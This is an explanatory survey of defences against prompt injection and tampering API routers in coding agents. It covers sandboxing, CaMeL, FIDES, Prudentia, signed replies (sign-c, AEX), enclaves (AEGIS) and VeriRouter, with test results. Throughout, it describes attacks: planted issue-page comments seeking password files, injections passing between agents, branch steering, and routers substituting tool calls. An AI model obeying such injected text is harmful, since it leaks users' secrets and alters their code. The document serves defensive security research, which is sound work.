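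A model with a built-in separation, as *ASIDE* proposes, could weaken David C's argument. But Hermon and colleagues included *ASIDE* in their tests of defences and found no combination that achieved both security and fidelity.

### When the label is false

Marks, rankings and separate channels all depend on accurate information about where each piece of text came from. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can change outside data but not the trusted messages, their role labels or the software that assembles the model's input, and Hermon and colleagues make a similar assumption. A router breaks these assumptions, so results that depend on them do not apply to it.

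The agent adds spotlighting marks before it sends a request, so the router can remove them or place its own text outside them. Training on the instruction hierarchy made GPT-5-Mini better at resisting messages that only imitated system messages, but it gives no protection when a router actually gives a message the system role. Han cites research in which an agent's own software, with no router involved, relabelled text from a tool as a user or system instruction while reassembling the conversation, and the model obeyed it.

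Where a classifier runs determines which attacks it can catch. One on the programmer's computer checks the issue page before the request reaches the router. One at the provider checks the request after the router has handled it, but will miss an added system message if it scans only tool results. A tool call that the router has substituted can be caught only by a check on the programmer's computer after the reply arrives. Without proof of what the model wrote, that check can rely only on the command's content, which did not reliably expose the altered code in Luo and colleagues' tests.

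## Designing agents so that injected text cannot do harm

Training and filters make a model less likely to obey a planted comment, but they can't rule it out. The other way to protect the programmer is to assume the model will sometimes obey, and to build the agent so that it can do little harm when it does. Truong-Le and colleagues call such measures containment controls. The simplest are old security practices that work for any program. The more ambitious ones restructure the agent so that text from the issue page never reaches the model that decides what to do.

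### Permissions, sandboxes and outgoing traffic

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its job requires. The programmer's agent has to edit one project folder, run the tests and read the issue page. It doesn't need the programmer's email, the company's cloud keys or permission to publish anything. A sandbox can enforce part of this by blocking access to files outside the project, regardless of the model's output. Limiting the agent's outgoing connections to a short list of sites reduces the number of places a stolen password could be sent.

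These controls are ordinary software, so clever wording on the issue page has no effect on them. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that an injection with limited impact in a tightly sandboxed agent could leak data or change systems in one with broad access to files and stored credentials. It also describes agents that browse while logged out of the user's accounts, and software that stops an agent from automatically opening web addresses that aren't already publicly indexed. The second measure targets attacks like EchoLeak, which put the stolen data inside a newly made address.

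An allowed site may still accept public posts. In the GitHub attack, the data was leaked in a comment on the same site that hosted the project. Sandboxes are also often optional. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* notes that users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, have to switch its sandbox on, and that OpenClaw's documentation calls the sandbox an imperfect boundary. Because an agent's needs change from one step to the next, granting each permission only for the step that requires it would be safer, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that this is awkward for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every day from an inbox.

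### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

An agent with narrow permissions can still have the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advises users never to give one agent all three. Almost any tool can send data out, since a web request, an image or a link can carry it. Willison considers MCP a particular problem because it encourages people to mix tools from different sources, and no vendor can protect a combination that the user chose. The programmer's agent has all three capabilities as soon as it can read the issue page and run shell commands with network access.

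Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this advice into a design rule. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of three properties unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. It may process untrustworthy input, have access to sensitive systems or private data, or change state and communicate externally. "Change state" makes the rule wider than Willison's, since it also covers deletions and payments. Meta gives three examples:

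- A travel assistant reads the web and holds the user's details, so it must ask before it books or pays.
- A research assistant reads the web and sends requests freely, so it runs in a browser without the user's accounts.
- An internal coding agent can change production systems, so it reads only material from trusted authors.

An agent can also switch arrangements. It might browse the web first and then lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

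The rule is easy to apply when designing an agent because it doesn't require estimating how well the model resists injection. But it can block legitimate work. The restriction on the internal coding agent would keep the programmer's agent from reading the bug report, which is on an issue page where strangers post. Meta adds that an agent that follows the rule can still give false answers, and that a user may blindly confirm a warning.

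### Six patterns for restricted agents

A finer approach lets the agent read untrusted text but prevents that text from triggering a consequential action. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six patterns for doing this in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so each pattern rules out some tasks.

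| Pattern | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it arrives in a result |
| Plan then execute | The agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Change the content of a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the answer about its own document wrong |
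| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text without tools | Change the values that the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and tool-less models | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the action chosen before the removal |

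Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. If the assistant fixes its plan before reading the calendar, a malicious calendar entry can't add a second recipient, but it can rewrite the body of the email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also work through ten applications. For a software engineering agent, they recommend only the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023.

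### How CaMeL would fix the failing test

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) extends the dual LLM pattern by recording where each value came from. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains its parts. A planning model writes a short Python program from the user's request and the tool descriptions, without seeing any tool results. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and returns values, but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and checks a security policy before each tool call.

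Suppose the programmer asks the agent to fix the test by installing whichever library version the issue page recommends. The planning model might write a program with these steps:

1. Run the tests and store the output.
2. Fetch the issue page and store its text.
3. Ask the quarantined model which library and version the page recommends, and store the answer.
4. Install that version.
5. Run the tests again and report the result.

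The interpreter records that the page's text came from a public source. The answer in step 3 comes from that text, so it carries the same record. If a comment on the page contains a request for the programmer's password file, the quarantined model may be fooled, but the most it can do is return a wrong answer, because it can't open or send a file and the program contains no step that does.

A wrong answer can still be harmful if it names an attacker's package. The plan includes an installation, so only the policy can stop the agent from installing that package. A company's policy might allow the agent to install a package only if the name came from the programmer or an approved list. Because this name came from a public page, the interpreter would block the call or ask the programmer.

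CaMeL's basic guarantee, control-flow integrity, is that the choice and order of tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Outside text may determine which of the plan's branches the agent takes, but it can't add a branch. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines these properties formally and reaches the same conclusion for agents with a fixed plan, where an injection can't add a call and can only make an answer wrong. The paper also shows why a fixed plan isn't enough. In one example without tracking, the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply, which the agent then sends as planned.

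The tool descriptions count as trusted here. If the developer of the bug-search server hides instructions in its description, the planning model will read them before it writes the program.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task completion vary with the model and the tester. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, report that designs of this kind reduce it by up to 30% on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office tools. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a competing design, reports a worse result. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The SecureClaw researchers had adapted CaMeL's published code to their test, which may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage.

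Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL with newer models and no policies, so their results show the effect of the fixed plan alone. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. It fell by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, as better models seem to write better plans.

They also split AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and launched 949 attacks on each model. CaMeL reduced the average success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, but nearly all of that improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so using it only reduced the number of tasks the model completed. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that an adaptive attacker might succeed more often.

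That possibility is the main reason to accept CaMeL's drawbacks, because its guarantee also covers injections that nobody has written yet. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an attacker that rewrote its text after learning only whether each attempt had worked. On GPT-4o-mini, five of the defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero. The adaptive attacker got past all five except Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls. One classifier that had blocked every fixed attack let 28% of the adaptive ones through.

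### FIDES and labels on data

CaMeL's planning model writes the whole program in advance. FIDES, from Microsoft, plans one step at a time and uses information-flow control, an older security technique that attaches labels to data and carries them along as programs combine it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each value two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. If z is derived from x and y, then z is trusted only if both x and y are, and

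readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, a summary of both can go only to Ben and Carla. One policy allows a consequential action only if untrusted data did not influence the decision to take it. Another allows the agent to send data only if every recipient may read it.

FIDES stores the issue page in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name, because everything the model decided after reading the page directly would count as untrusted. The model can pass the variable to a tool without seeing the contents, or query a quarantined model about them. It can also open the variable, but it then loses permission to take consequential actions.

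FIDES can force the quarantined model to answer in a fixed form, such as a single yes or no to whether a page recommends an upgrade. An attacker may be able to change the answer but can't fit an instruction into it. FIDES can therefore handle some tasks in which the next step depends on the page's text, without exposing the planning model to that text.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an undefended agent carried out 152 injections. FIDES carried out 21 with its policy checks switched off and none with them on. The zero is partly due to how the test was set up. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, and a company labelling its own data would not have a list of attacks to work from. They also left out attacks that changed only the wording of a message.

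The next table shows how many tasks the agents completed when nobody attacked them. "Checks only" is an ordinary agent that obeys the same policies but can't hide text in variables.

| AgentDojo suite | Tasks whose steps depend on what is read | No defence | Checks only | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 5.0% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
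| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Average task completion across the four suites fell from 84.3% with no defence to 50.0% with FIDES. Hiding text helped in every suite except travel, where the policies allowed many tools to run on untrusted data anyway and GPT-4o handled the variables poorly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

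### Fewer requests for approval

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that such comparisons are unfair because the benchmark lets an agent without these protections proceed as if someone had approved everything. In real use, that agent would stop and ask the user before each consequential action. The researchers instead counted how many tasks an agent completed without asking for help. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before each consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks on its own, and FIDES completed 50.1%.

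Their own design, Prudentia, reached 59.1%. It gives the planning model the policies so that the model can look for a plan that complies. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES over the whole benchmark (19.2 compared with 36.8) and completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%). In a separate test on simulated websites, Prudentia blocked every attack and needed no approvals. But the only user tasks in that test were posting a comment and upvoting a post, which an agent can do without reading anything a stranger wrote.

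Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a whole document instead of approving each action based on it. The user then answers one question instead of ten for an email with ten tasks, but a single careless answer causes the system to treat every instruction in the email as trusted.

Asking users fewer questions should reduce what Kolluri and colleagues call confirmation fatigue. The Frontier Model Forum warns that approvals users click through may create only an illusion of oversight. But the Prudentia results rest on the assumption that a person would recognise and reject any action that came from an injection. That assumption can fail, as in the WhatsApp demonstration, where the stolen messages were out of sight in the approval window. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that the window should show where the data came from, but leave the window's design to later work.

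Some products are moving away from asking users to approve actions. Willison reports that in 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team plans. Auto mode's automatic checks interrupt the user less often, but like any classifier, they can make mistakes.

### When the next step depends on the text

Most of CaMeL's failures in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues came from committing to a plan too early. An ordinary agent that gets an unexpected result can try something else, but CaMeL can do so only if its planning model allowed for that result in advance. In some runs, one agent couldn't find the data it had been asked for and returned data for a different machine or period, and the program continued without detecting the mismatch.

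Debugging consists largely of such surprises. The five-step plan above works only because the programmer had said that the fix was an upgrade. If the request had been just "fix the failing test", the planning model would have had to choose a repair without seeing the error message, or write a branch for every likely cause.

Setting up a project from its README is harder still, because the user names no action and leaves everything to the document. Ma and colleagues call such tasks "action-open" and found that attacks succeeded on them much more often than on tasks where the user had named the action. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed were action-open. Costa and colleagues count those failures as intended, because the agent would have had to follow instructions in an untrusted file. An agent that refuses to set up the project is safe, but the programmer will probably use a different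 agent to install it.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a screen, where almost anything can appear after a click. The planning model wrote programs in advance with about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo, and roughly half of each program never ran. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on a standard set of computer tasks. A task counted as solved if any of several independent attempts worked, so a user who runs the agent once should expect lower performance.

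### False data that contains no instruction

A fixed plan does not protect an agent from false information. If a comment on the issue page recommends a version with a known security hole, the quarantined model can extract the recommendation accurately, and the agent will install that version unless a policy forbids it. A detector that looks for instructions would also miss the comment, because it contains none.

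False content can also determine which step of the plan the agent takes next, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Many of their plans included a step to close cookie notices, which appear on most websites. An advertisement that looked like a cookie notice could get the agent to click through to the attacker's site. Control-flow integrity still held, because every action was in the plan. Foerster and colleagues tried checking the screen against the page's code and asking a second model, but found ways to defeat each check.

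A plan's branches can also leak information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes a plan that does one thing if the quarantined model answers 1 and another if it doesn't. An injection can make that answer depend on something in the user's private notes, so anyone who sees which action follows learns that information, even though the notes were never sent. Labels that track only the movement of data don't catch this leak. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite other researchers who found that CaMeL's interpreter misses some of these indirect effects, and FIDES isn't claimed to prevent them.

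### Agents that give orders to other agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues found another gap when agents work in teams. They set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked the team to send a colleague a summary of job applications. One agent read the database, a second summarised the result, and a third sent messages. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents treated the instruction as data, but the second agent's summary carried it into the request to the third. The third agent treated that request as its user's instructions and included the email to the outsider in its own plan.

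The planted text became trusted because it crossed from one agent to another, even though no agent had broken its own rules. Every attack that got past CaMeL in the larger test worked this way. The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately and rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result. With it, no attack succeeded against any of the five models, but the share of industrial tasks completed fell by another 3.2 percentage points.

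### Who writes the policies

Someone has to write the policies that set which sources to trust, which actions are consequential and who may read what. Peters-Gill and colleagues left policies out of their tests partly because any particular set would have been arbitrary. A company can write a sensible rule for a tool that sends email because the tool always does the same thing, but Foerster and colleagues point out that a click might log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

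A coding agent's shell raises a similar difficulty because it can run the tests, install a package or upload a folder. A single policy for the shell is either too loose or too strict, so the company would have to replace it with narrower tools and write a rule for each. If the rules block too much of the programmer's work, the company will be under pressure to relax them.

### A plan that arrives through a hostile router

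CaMeL and FIDES both protect against hostile data, but they assume that the planning model and its messages can be trusted. The FIDES paper (Costa et al.) lists the user's messages, the system messages, the tool descriptions and the model as trusted. Most of these pass through the programmer's router, which can change the request before the planning model sees it or replace the program that the model sends back.

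The interpreter on the programmer's computer would then enforce the wrong plan, because it has no record of what the model wrote and treats every step in the plan as the programmer's request. Suppose the router adds a step that sends a private file to an outside address. The policies in FIDES and Prudentia let an agent send data to someone who isn't on the list of readers if the agent made that decision in a trusted context, because the user presumably meant it to. The router's step appears to meet that condition, so the check would allow it.

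Controls that don't depend on who wrote the plan still work. A sandbox on the programmer's computer can keep the agent away from the password file, and a limit on outgoing connections can block the unknown address. Neither would stop a router from changing one line of a security fix inside the project folder, because the agent is supposed to edit files there.

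## Protecting messages between the agent and the model

A sandbox can limit the damage from a false tool call, but it can't identify one. To verify that a tool call is genuine, the programmer's agent needs either a connection to the model that doesn't pass through a router, or proof of what the model wrote and which request it was answering.

### Connecting directly to the provider

The simplest protection is to leave the router out. If the programmer enters the provider's own address in the agent's settings, a single TLS connection normally runs from the agent to the provider, and no router can read or change the messages. This adds no delay and protects requests, replies and secrets. Crosley puts it first in a list of advice for people who run agents.

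A programmer who connects directly to the model provider gives up the router's conveniences and any discount. Some people can't connect directly because the provider restricts access where they live. Those who can should still occasionally check the address the agent sends requests to, since malware or a shared configuration file can change it.

### Gates, screening and logs

A programmer who keeps using the router can have software on their own computer inspect each tool call before the agent runs it. Liu and colleagues tested a policy gate, a screening program and an append-only log. Crosley reports the full paper's results, which come from commands that the researchers' scripts generated, not from real router traffic.

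The policy gate blocks any shell command that downloads from a site, or installs a package, that is not on the programmer's approved lists. In the test, it stopped all 1,000 malicious commands, half of them plain payload injections and half dependency-targeted. It also stopped 1.0% of 1,000 harmless commands, all of them downloads from mirror sites the researchers had left off the list. But when the researchers simulated an attacker who knew about the gate, every sample got through, because an approved source can still hold harmful content. Liu and colleagues consider the gate the strongest control a programmer can deploy immediately, but only as a coarse filter.

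Crosley points out that the paper describes the gate inconsistently. In one passage it checks only sites, which would miss a harmful package from the usual registry, so a programmer needs lists of both sites and packages. The gate also has to keep running, because in Claude Code a checking program that crashes or times out does not block the tool call. The call goes ahead if the user has approved everything in advance.

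The screening program scores each tool call on features such as risky shell patterns and unusually random text. It flagged 89.0% of plain payload injections, 50.0% of dependency-targeted ones and 50.9% of those that a router delivers only under certain conditions. It also flagged 6.7% of harmless calls, which would mean about 20 false alarms on a job with 300 tool calls. With false alarms limited to 1%, the program caught 43.5% of the plain injections and almost none of the dependency-targeted ones.

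The log stores each request and reply, the router's address and a hash of the raw reply (a short value that changes if the reply does). Each entry takes about 1.26 kilobytes. If a router turns out to be dishonest, the log shows which sessions and credentials passed through it, but it doesn't prevent attacks. Crosley recommends removing secrets from the log and keeping it where the router can't reach it.

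Other client-side checks have done no better. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* tested an allowlist and four language models that reviewed each tool call, on the same 400 malicious changes that had got past every coding agent. Neither method was robust enough, and the reviewers' results varied widely. The agent reached the reviewers through official addresses that bypassed the router, so a programmer who could use this defence could probably also connect the agent directly to its model.

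Luo and colleagues ran several detectors on the exact part of the reply that their relay had changed. The best detector caught 30% of the altered solutions to programming problems and 9% of the altered Django fixes. They also tested CaMeL, which restricts an agent to a plan made in advance, on AgentDojo with Claude Opus 4.6. CaMeL cut the relay's success rate from 74.6% to about 14.5%, but the rate rose to 50.1% after they adapted the relay to CaMeL.

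All these checks rely on the tool call's content, because the programmer's computer has no copy of the model's original reply to compare it with. The log doesn't help, because it records only what arrived, which may differ from what the provider sent. Checks on incoming replies also can't protect the outgoing request, which the router has already read and may have changed.

### A signature from the provider: sign-c

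A digital signature can show where a tool call came from. The provider signs the call with a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, and the signature is valid only for the exact data the provider signed. Email has a similar system called DKIM, in which the sending domain signs selected parts of a message so the recipient can detect changes to them in transit.

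Luo and colleagues adapted this idea in sign-c, published in May 2026. It needs a small program, called a shim, on the programmer's computer and a signing gateway at the provider.

1. The shim signs the agent's request and sends it to the router.
2. The router reads what it needs, such as the model's name, and forwards the request.
3. The gateway checks the shim's signature and passes the request to the model.
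4. The gateway signs the tool calls in the model's reply, together with a hash of the request.
5. The shim checks the signature and discards the reply if anything in the signed part has changed.

The gateway signs the following data:

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

Here s identifies the session and t the turn, and including both prevents the router from reusing an old reply. The request is q, the part of the reply that the agent acts on is c, and H is the hash function. The function κ puts the data into a standard form, because honest routers reorder fields and change spacing, which would make a signature over every character fail on genuine replies. For a reply, the standard form keeps the tool calls in order, with their identifiers, names and arguments, and the reason the reply ended.

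A dishonest router could remove the signature and pretend the provider doesn't sign. The shim must therefore know in advance to expect a signature and which public key to check it with. It can get this information directly from the provider's website, or its developer can build it into the installation package. If the reseller who runs the router also supplies the shim, the shim can't be trusted either.

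With these precautions, a router can still refuse to forward a message, but the programmer will notice that.

Signing and checking messages, including optional encryption, added a median of 2.97 milliseconds, or 0.0167%, to calls that took about 17.8 seconds. On AgentDojo, the relay's attack success rate fell to 0%, and the agent completed 80.9% of users' tasks, compared with 87.2% with no attack and no defence.

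The zero follows from the design, since an altered tool call can't match its signature. False rejections are more informative, because a system that often blocks genuine replies would be unusable. The shim rejected none of 694 genuine replies on AgentDojo, but the tests covered only reordered fields and changed spacing. Routers also routinely reassemble replies from pieces and convert them to another provider's format, which the tests didn't cover. The researchers ran the signing gateway themselves, so no provider has yet shown that the scheme works in its own service.

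sign-c doesn't sign the ordinary text of a reply. A router could leave the tool calls alone and still change the explanation that the programmer reads. The optional encryption hides the body of each message from the router, but the text becomes readable again at the gateway.

### Why the signature must also cover the request

Signing only the model's reply would not reveal that the router had added a system message to favour a different library. The model would have written the resulting tool call itself, so the signature would be valid.

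The provider can close this gap by signing the reply together with a hash of the request it received. Software on the programmer's computer calculates the same hash from the request the agent sent, and the two match only if the request arrived unchanged. In the earlier notation, a signature on the reply alone supports Y = M(R_m), while the matching hashes show that R_m = R_c. The check also stops a router from answering one request with a genuine reply to another.

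sign-c binds requests to replies in this way, but Luo and colleagues define its standard form by the contents of a reply and are less clear about which parts of a request it keeps. Their published results are for altered replies. A provider adopting the scheme would have to make sure that the hash covers the system prompt and every message, since those are what a router would change.

Strict matching also rejects changes that customers want. If a company's gateway adds its rule about customers' names, R_m no longer equals R_c, and the check fails. A usable scheme must allow that change while rejecting the router's added system message.

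### AEX and signed receipts

AEX, published in March 2026, handles permitted changes with signed receipts. The agent's software attaches a request for proof to each message, along with a random number that makes old proofs harder to reuse. The software can ask for the signature to cover the whole request or only certain fields. A programmer might exclude a tracking number that the gateway always adds, but a router can then change that field without causing the check to fail.

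Each intermediary that changes the request signs a receipt containing the hashes from before and after the change. When the company's gateway adds its rule, for example, its receipt links the agent's original request to the longer version. The provider then signs the hash of the request it received, together with a hash of its reply. The programmer's computer follows the receipts from the first hash to the last. If a router in between has deleted the instruction to leave the login code alone, no acceptable receipt accounts for the difference, and the check fails.

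Replies can carry receipts too, for instance when a gateway removes sensitive details. AEX also covers replies that arrive in pieces, by linking the hashes:

chain_i = H(chain_(i−1) ‖ H_i)

H_i is the hash of piece i, and ‖ means that one value follows the other. The chain starts from the hash of the request. Changing, removing or reordering any piece changes the final value, which the provider signs. The provider can also sign intermediate values so that the agent can check the start of a reply before the rest arrives. If an intermediary has altered the reply, the agent has to wait for the whole reply before checking it.

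A receipt shows who made a change, but not whether the change was reasonable. The programmer also has to choose whose signatures to accept, and if those include the router operator's, the operator can vouch for its own changes. *AEX* adds that even a valid proof can't rule out a hidden prompt on the provider's side. The design doesn't encrypt anything, so every intermediary can still read the conversation.

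Checking a reply took a median of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds in five scenarios, and all 100 runs passed. The checks were quick, but the test ran on a single machine with a simulated provider, so it gives little evidence of how the system would work across several companies' servers.

### AEGIS and the sealed router

sign-c and AEX both depend on providers to sign replies. AEGIS, which Xie and colleagues published in June 2026, instead changes the router so that its operator can't read or alter the messages. Only the part that forwards them runs inside an enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or change. The operator's ordinary software still checks accounts, chooses a provider account and handles billing.

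Before anyone uses the router, the operator publishes the forwarding program's source code and records each release in a public log. The programmer, or someone they trust, reviews the code and builds it. The build produces a measurement, a hash that identifies that exact program.

A helper on the programmer's computer then opens a TLS connection that ends inside the enclave. The hardware supplies an attestation, a signed statement that a particular program is running there. The helper checks that the attestation contains the expected measurement, a fresh random number and a hash of the connection's certificate. It sends the programmer's request only if all three are correct, because a check made after sending would be too late to protect a password in the request.

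The enclave forwards the request unchanged to an address built into the reviewed program and returns the reply unchanged. Because the connection protects each piece of a reply as it arrives, an agent can act on the first tool call before the reply is complete. In the tests, all four attack classes that Liu and colleagues described worked against an ordinary router, and AEGIS blocked all of them.

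AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same forwarding program took 3.7 milliseconds without an enclave, so the enclave accounted for 2.0 milliseconds. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds. The delay grew to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 for a four-megabyte one, which is short compared with most model calls. AEGIS also forwarded 100 requests to each of three real services, and all succeeded.

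The programmer has to trust the hardware and the review of the code. AEGIS ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, and the researchers excluded physical attacks and leaks through the processor's behaviour. They kept the forwarding program to 851 lines so that people could realistically review it. They also planted ten faults in a small test version. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, and neither flagged the clean version. A programmer who uses an agent for this review shouldn't connect it through the router under review, because a dishonest operator could change the agent's conclusions.

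Encryption doesn't hide the size or timing of messages. Xie and colleagues cite research that reconstructed text from the sizes of the encrypted pieces in a streamed reply. A router's operator is well placed to do this because all the traffic passes through its machine. Padding the messages would help, but the prototype doesn't pad them.

AEGIS also removes some of the reasons for using a router. The enclave forwards everything unchanged, so it can't add a company's rules or convert between providers' formats. If the next server belongs to another reseller, that reseller can read and change the text unless it runs a similar enclave, which the prototype doesn't support.

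### VeriRouter and private rewriting

Some operators want to add text without showing it to customers. AEGIS forbids such additions, and an AEX receipt identifies who made a change but doesn't show that anyone approved it. VeriRouter, which Yao and colleagues published in October 2026, uses a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the router prove that it added only approved text without revealing that text.

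After the auditor approves the operator's private additions and its data for choosing models, the programmer's software receives commitments to them. These are codes that fix the contents without revealing them, so the operator can't swap in different text later without failing the proof.

Suppose the agent sends messages x_1 to x_N. The model may receive only a request of this form:

R_m = G_0 ‖ wrap(x_1) ‖ G_1 ‖ … ‖ wrap(x_N) ‖ G_N

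Each G is a possibly empty group of approved messages. wrap(x) keeps the original message whole and may put approved text before or after it. The router can therefore add an approved system message, but it can't delete, replace or reorder anything the programmer's agent sent.

This is stricter than how many real services work. A router that shortens a long conversation by dropping old messages would fail the check, even if the customer wanted it to do this. A router could add newly retrieved documents only if they were already in an approved collection.

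The provider signs a certificate that covers the request's ID, the model's name, a commitment to R_m, and a hash of the reply. The programmer's software checks that the router's proof uses the same commitment, which shows that the model answered a permitted version of the programmer's request. A separate proof shows that the router chose the model according to its approved rules.

The average turn took 28.68 seconds without VeriRouter. Proving a new choice of model on every turn added 4.08 seconds (14.24%). When the router chose a model once and kept it for the whole session, the added time fell to 0.11 seconds per turn (0.38%). Over a 200-turn job, VeriRouter would add about 14 minutes in the first case and 22 seconds in the second.

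A coding agent might have to wait longer than the delays measured in VeriRouter's tests, which used ordinary conversations on a server with 32 virtual processors and 256 gigabytes of memory. The proofs took an average of 21.92 seconds of computing time for the choice of model and 4.24 seconds for the rewriting. VeriRouter hides most of this time by working on the proofs while the model writes its answer, so short answers leave more of the delay exposed. The rewriting proof took 8.06 seconds when the longest message reached 4 kilobytes, and an issue page or a test log can easily be larger.

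Yao and colleagues assume that providers are honest and do not collude with the router. A company that ran both the router and the model could sign a false certificate. VeriRouter hides the operator's additions from the programmer, but does not hide the programmer's text from the operator.

### How the designs compare

The table shows how each option deals with a dishonest router, assuming that the programmer's software enforces the checks.

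| Design | Changed request | Changed response | Secret reading | Provider must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | No |
| Policy gate | Not detected | Blocks some harmful commands | Not prevented | No |
| sign-c | Detected if the hash covers the whole request | Detected in tool calls | Prevented only with optional encryption | Yes |
| AEX | Detected unless a trusted intermediary signed for it | Detected unless a trusted intermediary signed for it | Not prevented | Yes |
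| AEGIS | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented, apart from size and timing | No |
| VeriRouter | Detected unless the addition was approved | Detected | Not prevented | Yes |

Signatures don't stop a router from copying secrets, so a programmer using a router without encryption should keep passwords out of the conversation, limit what each credential can do, and replace any credential that may have passed through a dishonest router.

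AEGIS offers the most protection among the designs that keep a router, but the router's operator has to install it, and an operator who wants to alter traffic won't. An honest operator could use it to show customers that it can't alter their traffic. Xie and colleagues note that some gateways already run in enclaves, but say that customers can check those enclaves only after sending their text, and that the gateways run larger programs that can change messages.

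### Whether providers sign their replies

No major provider is known to sign its tool calls. Liu and colleagues found none that did in April 2026, and the MCP specification had no signing mechanism either. On 2 October, Crosley wrote that providers had yet to ship signed responses. That is the latest evidence, so a provider could have launched them in the two months since.

The added computing time is too short to be a serious obstacle. Generating a VeriRouter certificate took the provider an average of 3.84 milliseconds, and a sign-c signature took about two. Luo and colleagues suggest putting the signature in one extra field that existing software can ignore. They sent the proposal to the developers of New API and to agent vendors, including Anthropic. But signatures would help only if providers kept publishing their keys reliably and agents refused unsigned replies. *AEX* lists shared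 test cases and a public checking library among the work still to do.

Providers may also have little commercial reason to sign. Customers who connect directly already have TLS, so signing would mainly benefit people who use routers, some of which compete with the provider on price. Yao and colleagues argue, however, that signing would protect a provider's reputation, because a reseller could no longer pass off a cheaper model's answers as the provider's own.

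### Genuine messages can still carry injections

Suppose the provider does sign its replies and every check succeeds. The agent opens the issue page, where a stranger has posted a comment asking for the programmer's password file, and includes the page in its next request. The router forwards that request unchanged. If the model follows the comment's instructions, it writes a tool call that sends the file to the stranger, and the provider signs it. The shim accepts the call because neither the agent's request nor the model's reply was altered.

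AEGIS would deliver the same comment unchanged and hide it from the router's operator. It would also deliver a false description from a tool server, because the agent itself puts that description in the request.

Verifying replies would stop a router from replacing the planning model's output in CaMeL or FIDES, but those systems would still need their policies to guard against harmful packages that a stranger recommends on the issue page.
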